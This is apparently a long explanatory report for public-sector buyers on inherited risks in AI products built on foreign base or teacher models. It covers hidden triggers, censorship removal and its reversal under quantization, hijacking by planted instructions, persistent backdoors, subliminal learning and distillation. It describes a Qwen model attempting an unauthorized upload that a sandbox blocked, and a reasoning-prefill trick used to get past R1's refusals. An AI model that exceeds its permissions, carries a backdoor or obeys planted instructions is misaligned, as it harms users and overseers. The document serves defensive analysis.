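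The opposite response is that the lack of a case means little because tests are so weak. The House Homeland Security Committee's report warns in one of its findings that the behavior of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is true, and simple arithmetic shows how much it matters.

Suppose an office starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a harmful trigger. If it tries 100,000 random prompts, which have a 9.5% chance of revealing the trigger if there is one, and finds nothing, its suspicion should fall only to about 9.1%. If it instead used a scanner that finds 87% of triggers, as Microsoft's did across all 47 models, a clean result should reduce its suspicion to about 1.4%. The larger drop is justified only if a real attacker's trigger would resemble those in Microsoft's tests.

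Weak tests therefore do little to change a buyer's initial suspicion, and the disagreement is about how strong that suspicion should be. The difficulty of detecting triggers doesn't settle this, because it applies to every model. An employee, or an outsider with a few hundred poisoned documents, could also plant a trigger in an American model that its tests would miss. Treating Chinese models differently requires a further reason to think that their developers are more likely to plant triggers.

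Chinese law requires companies to support state intelligence work and keep it secret, and the Chinese government has an interest in access to American networks. These facts make a planted trigger more plausible in a Chinese model than in one from a friendly country, but not likely in any particular model. Intelligence agencies also have cheaper and more reliable options, such as exploiting software flaws or hijacking AI agents with hidden text.

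The lack of a known case is therefore mild evidence that planted triggers are rare, and very weak evidence that a particular model is free of them. How much a buyer should worry depends on what an attacker would gain. A trigger in a military planning system could be decisive if it worked once at the right moment, so it makes sense to avoid developers under an adversary's control even without proof of a trigger. A developer that planted a trigger to spoil food-aid summaries would risk its reputation for very little gain.

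### Limits that work without clearing the weights

A trigger changes what a model writes, but it cannot give the model a network connection, password or permission that the office's software withholds. If the summarizer runs on an isolated server and can only return text to a caseworker, the worst direct effect of a trigger is a bad summary.

Caseworkers can catch bad summaries by checking a random sample against the files, and the detection formula gives better odds here. If a trigger corrupted one summary in 200, checking 600 summaries would have a 95% chance of catching at least one bad summary. A trigger that affected one file in a million would almost certainly go undetected, but an office with 100,000 files a year would probably not encounter it by chance in a given year.

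This reasoning fails when one activation is enough to cause serious harm. An agent that can email the whole case database could expose every case at once, and an attacker who knows the trigger could activate it deliberately by putting it in a document uploaded with an application. The office should therefore set the agent's permissions as if the trigger will eventually fire. If the agent can read only the open case and cannot send anything without approval, one activation exposes or damages one case at most.

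The Qwen incident shows the value of such limits. The sandbox had no route to the internet, so it blocked the upload without Cohere needing to know why the model attempted it. Bot Mutiny quotes Cohere's warning that the upload would have gone through unnoticed on a developer's ordinary internet-connected laptop. A blocked request can also leave a log entry, which gives staff a reason to investigate behavior that their tests missed.

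Monitoring the model's internal activity might eventually help too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which simple detectors, without being given the trigger, ranked triggered behavior as more suspicious than normal behavior more than 99% of the time. Catching a trigger as it fires may therefore be easier than finding it beforehand. But researchers had built those models, and a detector might do worse on a trigger planted by someone else.

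Permission limits also protect against hijacking and ordinary mistakes, so the office does not have to work out what caused a strange action. But they make an agent slower and less useful, because people have to approve more of what it does. They offer less protection in some jobs. A model that writes code for a power grid's control software can cause harm through a single flaw that a reviewer overlooks, so its buyer has to rely much more on trust in whoever trained the model.

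## What a fine-tuned model keeps from its base

A vendor that fine-tunes a foreign model starts with the developer's weights and adjusts them until the model does better on the vendor's examples. The fine-tuned model keeps most of the base model's knowledge. If the base model was easy to hijack, the fine-tuned one probably is too, unless someone trained it to resist. Retraining can remove much of a model's censorship, but in one well-studied case the censorship came back when the model was compressed.

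### How fine-tuning changes the weights

During fine-tuning, software takes an example, such as a case file with a good summary, and calculates how probable that summary is under the current weights. It then shifts the weights slightly to make the summary more probable, and repeats this for thousands of examples. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. A matrix (table) of weights W becomes W' = W + ΔW, where ΔW is the sum of all the small shifts.

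Fine-tuning corrects only the errors that its training examples bring out. If none of the vendor's case files mentions Taiwan or contains a hidden trigger, training does not directly correct the base model's responses to those inputs. Those responses may still change as a side effect, because the same weights contribute to many kinds of answer.

A cheaper method, called low-rank adaptation, leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

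W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W. Their product is the same size as W, so it can shift every weight in W, but only in combinations of 16 basic patterns. The vendor can ship B and A as a small separate file called an adapter, and removing the adapter restores the base model exactly.

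A small change in a model's weights can change its behavior a lot, because an answer often depends on a few choices between words with similar probabilities. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) note in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that refusals from DeepSeek-R1 commonly begin with "Sorry". If training makes "Okay" slightly more probable than "Sorry" as the first word, the rest of the answer is likely to change too.

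An even smaller edit can remove refusals altogether. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) tested an "abliterated" version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the Alibaba model that tried to upload a file during Cohere's test. Abliteration deletes a single direction in the model's internal calculations that researchers have linked to refusing. The edit changed 144 matrices and, according to its published description, used the same direction in all of them. For a matrix with 4,096 rows, that direction would have only 4,096 numbers. The edited model no longer refused any of Ko's questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

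### R1 1776, a retrained DeepSeek model

The most closely examined attempt to train censorship out of a Chinese model is R1 1776, which the American AI search company Perplexity released in February 2025. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company's account of the work. Human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity used the list to build a multilingual classifier for these topics, then searched its users' prompts, with their permission, for examples. It paired the resulting 40,000 prompts with factual answers and trained DeepSeek-R1 further on them. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that Perplexity did not disclose where the answers came from.

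Perplexity tested the result on more than 1,000 sensitive questions in several languages, with people and AI models grading the answers. For a smaller version with 70 billion weights, Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* reports that the censorship score fell from 80.53 to 0.2, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 88.52 to 88.40. Scores on a science test and a math test also barely changed.

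Knowledge survived fine-tuning partly because censorship had not erased it from the base model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that three leading Chinese open-weight models scored below 30% for honesty on censored subjects, but became much more truthful when researchers used techniques to elicit the withheld knowledge.

Outside researchers confirmed the main claim for English. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that the original R1 censored and that three models from OpenAI and Meta did not treat as unsafe. R1 1776 censored none of them. However, when the researchers got around the original's censorship on 600 of the prompts and had two OpenAI models compare the answers, the judges found the original more accurate than R1 1776 in 58% and 62.5% of cases. In one answer, R1 1776 described the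 dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of the Charter 08 manifesto, and the judge marked both claims as false. AI judges make mistakes, but an office should not assume that a model trained to answer more questions will answer them correctly.

A more serious problem appeared when R1 1776 was compressed. Companies often quantize models, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Rager and colleagues built a program that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss, and ran it on the 70-billion-weight R1 1776. A copy compressed to 8 bits per weight refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics in both English and Chinese, while the uncompressed copy refused none of them. Asked about Tiananmen Square, the compressed copy gave the same stock refusal as DeepSeek's original.

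Perplexity's own customers had the same problem. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had evaluated the uncompressed model but was running a compressed, more heavily censored one in its online service. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025. Naseh and colleagues sent their prompts to the same service and saw no censorship, so they may have tested it after the fix.

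A forum post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, suggests that rounding the weights undid the retraining. An 8-bit format can store only 256 values. Suppose neighboring values are 0.001 apart, and retraining moved a weight from 0.0412 to 0.0414. Both numbers round to 0.041, so the change disappears. Other small changes will cross a rounding boundary and become a full step of 0.001, so rounding erases some changes and enlarges others. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because it depends on how far retraining moved the weights, which the post does not measure.

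Merging two models can also weaken a repair. In the simplest kind of merge, a developer averages the weights of two models with the same base. If the base weights are W and training added Δ₁ to one model and Δ₂ to the other, the average is W + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂, which keeps all of the base and half of each change. A merge of R1 1776 with an ordinary R1 derivative would contain half of the change from Perplexity's retraining, and only a test could show whether the repair still works. Perplexity's *R1 1776* page on Hugging Face lists one merge, 11 further fine-tuned models and 12 compressed versions.

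### Other languages and remaining slant

The evidence on other languages is mixed. TechCrunch's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*, published in March 2025, describes a developer who gave several models 50 requests critical of the Chinese government. R1 1776 refused many of them in Chinese. The developer suspected that the retraining had not carried over well to Chinese, where training data contains less criticism of the government. The test came before Perplexity's April fix, so compression may also have contributed to the refusals.

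Microsoft later got a better result by retraining R1 itself on about 350,000 examples in several languages. It tested its model on 3,300 prompts, in 11 languages, about subjects the original had blocked. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* reports that the new model answered 99.3% of them and that R1 1776 did equally well. Perplexity had reported no loss of reasoning ability in R1 1776, but Microsoft found that it had become much worse at math problems in Chinese, so retraining can cause damage that a model's developer does not check for.

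A model can also answer every question and still be slanted. Ko measured this by asking models whether they agreed with pairs of opposing statements about Taiwan, and scoring them from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taiwan's official position). Removing refusals from the Qwen model raised its scores by 0.21 to 0.34, but the edited model still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, whether asked in English, in the traditional characters used in Taiwan or in the simplified ones used on the mainland. A four-sentence system prompt had a much larger effect, raising the edited model's scores to at least 0.93.

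Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and has a stake in the question, and all the models in the study were heavily compressed. But the study also reports unfavorable results for an American model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt gave a 91% probability of "yes" to the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic when it was written in simplified characters, and 6% when the same sentence was in traditional characters. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers also got more Beijing-friendly answers from GPT-4o and Claude Opus in Chinese than in English. An office cannot avoid this problem just by choosing a product with an American base.

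An office that only wants summaries can take some reassurance from Naseh and colleagues, who had the original R1 summarize and translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. They found no censorship in either task, even though R1 censored direct questions about such subjects. However, they defined censorship as refusals and stock answers, so they might not have counted a summary that left out one awkward fact. The office would therefore still need its paired practice files.

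### Weak resistance to hijacking

No public test appears to compare a commercial fine-tuned product with its own base for vulnerability to agent hijacking, so the evidence is indirect. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) tested whether ten code-writing models would follow instructions planted in the material they were given. Models trained only to continue text followed the planted instructions 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 84.5% for models that were also trained to follow users' instructions. That extra training made the models more useful but barely safer against this attack, and a vendor's training on case summaries probably wouldn't help much either.

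Narrow training can make a model harder to hijack if it starts before the model has learned to follow general instructions. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes training such models only to summarize, so that they would treat a command hidden in a document as more text to summarize. Attacks succeeded much less often than against ordinary instruction-following models, but some still worked, and the models that wrote better summaries tended to be easier to hijack. The vendor in the office's example would more likely start from a finished chat model, which already follows instructions.

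Training aimed directly at the weakness also works. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports that GPT-5-Mini became more resistant to hidden instructions after further training on which instructions should take priority when they conflict. A vendor that has done something similar should be able to show the office how the base model and the product compare on hijacking tests.

Using a public base model also gives attackers a copy to test attacks on. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that jailbreaks developed on a base model worked better on models fine-tuned from it than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models did. A vendor that keeps its own weights secret can still have this problem, whichever country the base came from.

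### Hidden triggers after more training

If someone planted a trigger in the base model, a vendor's fine-tuning might weaken it, leave it unchanged or make it worse. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that simple triggers tend to fade as users keep training a model. But triggers the researchers designed to last showed more than 99% persistence through several rounds of fine-tuning, in both Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. A capable attacker would presumably use triggers designed to last.

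Even a weakened trigger can be hard to notice. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a trigger that made a model reveal its system prompt, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The trigger still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so a vendor that checked only accuracy would not have detected the trigger.

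Fine-tuning can also activate a dormant planted behavior. *All-in-One* (2026) describes a model that behaved normally until someone modified it. When the researchers fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, the planted behavior appeared within 100 training steps and was still there after 1,500. With programming exercises, the behavior stayed off or appeared weakly and then faded. Neither dataset contained anything harmful, and the researchers could not yet predict which data would activate the behavior.

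These experiments weaken a vendor's claim that its own training has cleaned the model, although they do not make a planted trigger more likely. The review of weight changes described earlier would not rule out a trigger inherited from the base either, because the trigger would be in the weights both before and after fine-tuning.

### Safety behavior that the vendor can weaken

A vendor can add risks of its own when it fine-tunes a model, for example by unintentionally weakening the base model's refusals of harmful requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarizes earlier studies in which training on harmless, general-purpose examples partly removed a model's safeguards. Examples with lists, bullet points or math tended to do the most damage, and the sample case summaries a vendor trains on could easily be full of bullet points.

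*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment in which adapters for three models were trained with one pass through Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The models were then given harmful requests without any jailbreak. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmfulness of their answers averaged 0.30 for a Llama model and 0.20 and 0.22 for two Qwen models, substantially higher than before the training.

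The effect depends heavily on the data. In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), fine-tuning on legal or cybersecurity material made models easier to attack, while a general harmless dataset raised the success rate of attacks by only 1.6 percentage points on average. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed roughly the same, so a vendor could not have detected the added vulnerability from them.

Safety training seems fragile because it changes so little of the model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites research showing that it mainly affects the first few words of an answer and depends on a small share of the weights. *DataShield* (2026) found that a fine-tuned Llama model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but was more likely to comply with the harmful ones than before. Fine-tuning might accidentally weaken political refusals in the same way, although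 a buyer shouldn't count on it.

A vendor can also make a model safer. Microsoft included 110,000 examples of safe behavior when it retrained R1, and reports that the result produced less harmful content than either the original or R1 1776. It also warns that R1's other limitations remain, including security concerns. If a fine-tuned assistant on the office's public website helps a stranger write a phishing email, the foreign developer may have trained the base model poorly, or the domestic vendor may have undone training that worked. Testing the base and fine-tuned models with the same requests would show which.

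### What a buyer can infer from the name of the base

If a vendor truthfully says that its product is "fine-tuned from model X", the office learns where to look for problems. It can read published tests of X, check whether X has known weaknesses and choose its own tests accordingly, but it cannot assume that X's scores apply to the product.

| Trait | What to expect if the base has it | What to test in the product |
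|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Mostly kept, including facts that are now out of date | Questions about current eligibility rules |
| Censorship or slant | Probably kept unless the vendor trained against it | Paired practice files in every language applicants use |
| Weak resistance to hijacking | Probably kept unless the vendor trained against it | Forged documents with hidden instructions, using the product's real tools |
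| A hidden trigger | May persist, fade or become active | A scan of the vendor's weights, if the vendor allows it, and strict permissions whatever the result |
| Refusal of harmful requests | May be weaker than in the base | Harmful requests, especially if the public can write prompts |

Counting refusals would miss some censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that when researchers switched to Chinese, models tended to dodge sensitive requests instead of refusing them. Someone who reads Chinese should therefore check the content of the answers.

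Outdated knowledge may be the most common inherited fault in this office's work. Microsoft notes that its retrained R1 has the same knowledge cutoff as the original, so any information it has about later events came from the new training examples. If income limits for food aid changed after the cutoff, an assistant could apply the old ones without indicating any uncertainty. The vendor can supply the current rules in the system prompt, and the office can test whether the assistant uses them.

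When the base is open-weight, the office or an outside tester can download it and run the same practice files through the base and the vendor's product. If both leave out an applicant's medical costs, the fault probably came from the base. If only the product does, the likely cause is the vendor's training, system prompt or filters, and the vendor should be able to fix it.

The test has to run on the version caseworkers will use, with the same compression, system prompt and tools. Perplexity evaluated one copy of its model and served customers another. A contract should require the vendor to tell the office before compressing the model further, changing its base or retraining it, so that staff can repeat the tests first.

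## What a distilled model takes from its teacher

A distilled model is trained on its teacher's outputs and need not contain any of its weights, so it mostly picks up skills and habits that appear in those outputs. Small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained much of its reasoning ability but, in one large English test, almost none of its censorship. Researchers have also made models pass on preferences through text that never mentions those preferences, though this usually works best when teacher and student start from the same base model.

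### How a student learns from a teacher

The benefits office's second vendor uses several thousand practice files as prompts. It runs each file through the foreign teacher, perhaps several times, filters out summaries that are too long or include facts not in the file, and trains its American model on the rest. Because the vendor picks the prompts and the filter, it largely decides which of the teacher's behaviors the student can copy.

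At each point in a summary, the teacher gives every possible next piece of text v a probability p_T(v), and the student gives it p_S(v). If the vendor can read the teacher's probabilities, it can train the student to match them. The usual loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up the following over the whole vocabulary:

L = Σ p_T(v) × ln[p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

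If the vendor has only the teacher's text, it knows which piece w the teacher wrote but not how likely the alternatives were. The loss is then:

L = −ln p_S(w)

Suppose the teacher gives "income" a 70% chance of coming next, "earnings" 20% and "wages" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The first loss is about 0.085, and training on it corrects all three probabilities at once. If the teacher wrote "income", the second loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and training on it only makes "income" more likely. Over many summaries, the second loss leads to the same 70/20/10 split because the teacher sometimes writes "earnings" or "wages". The student needs more text to learn the split this way.

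A model served through an API normally returns only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely alternatives, so the second loss applies. A vendor that downloads an open-weight teacher can compute every probability and use either loss. The first loss is awkward to use when the two models split text into different tokens. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dealt with this by comparing only the tokens that both models shared.

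In on-policy distillation, a newer variant, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for it. Alibaba used both approaches to make its small Qwen3-8B from a much larger Qwen3 model, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025).

### American bases with a Chinese teacher

DeepSeek used the text-only method to make six small models from R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, describes about 805,000 training examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly in math and coding. An intermediate version of R1 answered each problem several times, and DeepSeek kept only correct answers whose reasoning was readable and didn't mix languages. The other 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.

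Four of the students started as Qwen models from Alibaba, and two as Llama models from Meta. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B therefore has an American base model and a Chinese teacher. Most of its general knowledge comes from Meta's training, but it learned from DeepSeek's examples to reason at length before answering.

Naseh and colleagues gave all six students the 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors. Each student censored about 15 to 30 of them (0.15% to 0.30%). Most of these concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. In one case the student identified itself as DeepSeek-R1 and then refused to answer. The researchers think a few censored answers may have slipped into the training examples.

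Other evidence points to more censorship than this. Perplexity measured heavy censorship in the 70-billion-weight Llama student before retraining it. Compressing the retrained model brought back DeepSeek's stock refusal about Tiananmen Square, which the Llama model probably did not learn from Meta. Differences between the tests could explain part of the gap. Naseh and colleagues tested only in English and counted refusals and stock answers, while Perplexity tested in several languages.

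How a test starts the model's reasoning could also affect the result. Naseh and colleagues got around the original R1's censorship on 97.86% of the prompts by starting its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", repeated if necessary. Software that automatically starts a student's reasoning might hide censorship in the same way. The low rates are therefore good evidence about one setup, and a buyer would need to repeat the test in its own setup.

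A second experiment by the same researchers shows that a student can learn to censor from a small number of censored answers. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 reasoning examples, which raised its score on a math test from 77.0% to 84.6%. When they repeated the training with 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan mixed in, the student gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and censored other sensitive subjects more often. Its math score was still 81.2%, and its scores on two other tests rose slightly, so a vendor checking only those scores would have seen little wrong.

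The form of the censored answers also mattered. Training on ten randomly chosen censored answers produced a censorship rate of 82%, but training on one fixed refusal paired with ten different questions produced 98.5%. The student's base model was Chinese, and an American one might need more examples. Even so, the vendor has good reason to search its training summaries for political subjects and stock phrases before training on them.

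*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six Llama and Qwen models before and after distillation from R1. Most became worse at refusing risky questions and at answering them responsibly. The 70-billion-weight Llama model improved on both, possibly because its original training had included little Chinese. Rates of harmful answers across the six models ranged from 0% to 14.29% before distillation and from 1.13% to 6.77% afterward.

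*aiXamine* (2026) reports that distillation from R1 sharply reduced a 14-billion-weight Qwen model's resistance to hostile prompts, while another distillation method, used for the Cogito models, increased resistance. Distillation therefore does not necessarily make a model less safe.

The students may not have inherited this weakness from R1. DeepSeek had given R1 separate safety training, using 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found no record of similar training for the students. Training on hundreds of thousands of math and coding examples could have weakened the base models' own refusals, as ordinary fine-tuning often does. None of these studies tested whether the students were as easy to hijack as R1.

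### Preferences that pass through numbers

The R1 students learned from text that showed how the teacher behaved. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a trait could also pass through text that showed no sign of it. A teacher with a favorite animal passed the preference to a student trained only on lists of numbers the teacher had generated. They reported the same effect for misalignment, using a teacher trained to behave badly.

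Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely repeated the number experiment with open-weight models. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550". They filtered out every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. They trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each.

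Before training, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%. A person reading the numbers could not have spotted the preference, and a filter for animal words would have had nothing to remove.

Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem to explain the effect, and a simplified version shows the idea. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's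 change is then a positive multiple of:

d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

Because a square cannot be negative, the step never takes the student further from the teacher, to a first approximation, and it usually brings the two closer, even if the input is a list of numbers. Training the student to imitate the teacher on one task also moves it toward whatever else the teacher learned, because the same weights are used for both.

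The theorem requires the student and teacher to share a starting point. If the student has a different base, its table J is different, and the overlap could be positive, negative or zero. Cloud and colleagues did not find transfer in their experiments between models that had started from independent weights. The theorem also covers only small steps and does not predict how much of a trait will pass, so a student could move slightly toward a wolf-loving teacher and still prefer dogs.

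### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues found that small changes in the setup could remove the effect. They trained one student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen. A vendor could miss an inherited preference by testing with a different system prompt from the one its customers use.

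In these experiments, subliminal learning also depended on the adapter's rank, which is the number of patterns in it. The effect was strongest at middling ranks of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They also saw no effect in Llama 3.1. They concluded that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behavior.

Tang and colleagues disagree in part. They produced the effect by training all 160 million weights of Pythia-160M, a small research model, so the effect does not require adapters. They also found the effect between models with different bases, though it was usually much weaker. The table gives their results for students trained on number lists. The middle column shows how many students preferred the target animal more than every comparison student did, and the last column shows the typical increase among only those students.

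| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
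| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

These results weaken the claim that a shared base is necessary, but they support the view that a shared base helps a lot when the student is trained only on text. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after such long training that the students got worse at ordinary language, and a company would probably have stopped sooner.

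Part of the explanation may be how often the teacher used each number. When the researchers replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, while OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more in some models than in others.

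A shared base mattered much less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including some that combined Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. The student's training data included the teacher's raised probability for "bear", even where the text never used the word. Removing animal names from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer. A vendor that distills from probabilities therefore can't rely on a filter that checks only the text.

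*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect in models that interpret images. A teacher with a visual preference passed on part of it to a student through numerical labels for an unrelated task. The teacher and student again started from the same model.

### Biases hidden in ordinary answers

The vendor's summaries are text, which can carry much more than lists of numbers. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which Draganov and colleagues had a biased teacher give short answers to ordinary questions. They removed every explicit mention of the bias, such as a liking for the United Kingdom or for Catholicism. Students from other model families, including Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT, still acquired it. Language-model filters did not reliably catch the bias, even when their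 instructions named it.

This is closer to the vendor's situation than the number experiments, because it crosses model families and uses normal text. It also suggests that checking summaries one at a time might not be enough. Jürß and Liò therefore looked at whole datasets. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the list for an unbiased model's answer to the same question, and averaged the differences. They then searched for the words closest to that average.

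When a clean copy of the teacher was available, a word related to the bias was among the 20 closest in 97% of cases, with false alarms in 7%. When the teacher was unknown, the rates were 57% and 11%. A vendor knows its own teacher but seldom has a clean version of it, so its results would probably be closer to the second pair of rates. The method detects the subject of a bias but does not show whether the answers favor or oppose it. Every answer in the test datasets came from a biased teacher, so a bias in a small share of the summaries would be harder to find.

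### Chinese models with American teachers

In a joint advisory published in September 2026 (AA26-251A), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The US agencies allege that the companies collected billions of tokens (pieces of text), probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and used networks of resellers to get around regional restrictions and hide who was querying the models.

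| Company | Models it allegedly improved | American models it allegedly used |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 and V3 | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 and K3 | GPT-4o for K2, Claude Fable 5 for K3, and others |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Versions of Claude, and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | M2 | Versions of Claude and Gemini |
| StepFun | Step 4 | Versions of Claude and GPT |
| Z.ai | Its own models | GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Opus |

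The dates in at least one of these claims conflict. The advisory says that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Those two models could have contributed only to later updates. The list for Moonshot also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have downloaded.

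American companies had made similar accusations before. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese labs and Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically and found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. These are claims by competitors, but only the companies can see their own traffic.

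None of the six companies appears to have answered the advisory publicly, but the Chinese government has. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry also rejected the claims.

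DeepSeek's earlier account of its training, in *DeepSeek-R1*, states that the company trained the base model behind R1 on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. It acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. This account covers only the first stage of training and does not rule out that DeepSeek used outputs from American models later.

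The governments mainly disagree about whether the companies had permission. Permission matters for contracts and trade, but it doesn't change what a student model learns from its teacher's answers. The student may still miss some of the teacher's useful behaviors. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House warning that distillation can strip out an American model's guardrails, which is consistent with the weaker refusals of most R1 students.

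The advisory also recommends that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful for training. If this works, a Chinese model could learn flaws that an American company introduced on purpose. An American benefits office that later downloaded the model would get those flaws too.

This makes it difficult to base a rule only on whose outputs a model was trained on. If a rule treated every model trained on another's outputs as its descendant, through every generation, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B would descend from R1 and so count as Chinese. If the advisory is correct, R1 would itself descend from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, and so would the distilled Llama model. Kimi K3 would descend from Claude Fable 5. An office that had to avoid descendants of Chinese models but could buy descendants of American ones would find the same product in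 both groups.

Web text would bring even more models under the rule. Nearly any model trained on recent web pages has learned from some chatbot's answers, so most new models would count as OpenAI's descendants. Regulators could exclude accidental exposure or set a minimum share of the training data, but even a small share can have a large effect. In the Taiwan experiment, 30 answers among about 1,000 were enough to make a student model censor its answers to nearly every question on the subject.

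### What the vendor's student would probably inherit

The vendor's student model will probably learn the foreign teacher's skill at summarizing, along with any habit that appears regularly in the practice summaries. If the teacher tends to leave out medical costs, the student probably will too. The student is likely to pick up political censorship only if the practice files involve the censored subjects and the filter keeps the censored answers. Whether the student refuses harmful requests will depend on its American base model and on how much the new training weakens that model's refusals.

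A hidden trigger in a teacher is less likely to reach the student than a trigger in a base model is to reach a model built from it. If no practice file contains the trigger, the bad behavior won't appear in the outputs the student learns from. But the experiments with numbers show that a student can learn things that don't appear in its examples. It is not known whether a trigger could pass this way, or whether a student inherits its teacher's weak resistance to hijacking.

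The evidence is thinnest for subliminal learning in commercial products. Most of the detailed experiments used models with 160 million to 7 billion weights and harmless preferences that are easy to count. A company making a large model usually mixes outputs from several teachers with human writing, then trains the model further with rewards for good answers. These steps might dilute a hidden preference or leave it intact, and no public experiment appears to have tracked such a preference through the whole process.

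The office can still test for the habits that matter to it. It can compare the base with the product, as it would for a fine-tuned model, and add the teacher to the comparison. If the American base mentions medical costs but the teacher and the product both omit them, the omission probably came through distillation. The vendor could then correct the training summaries and retrain without replacing the base.

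## How to find out which model a product is built on

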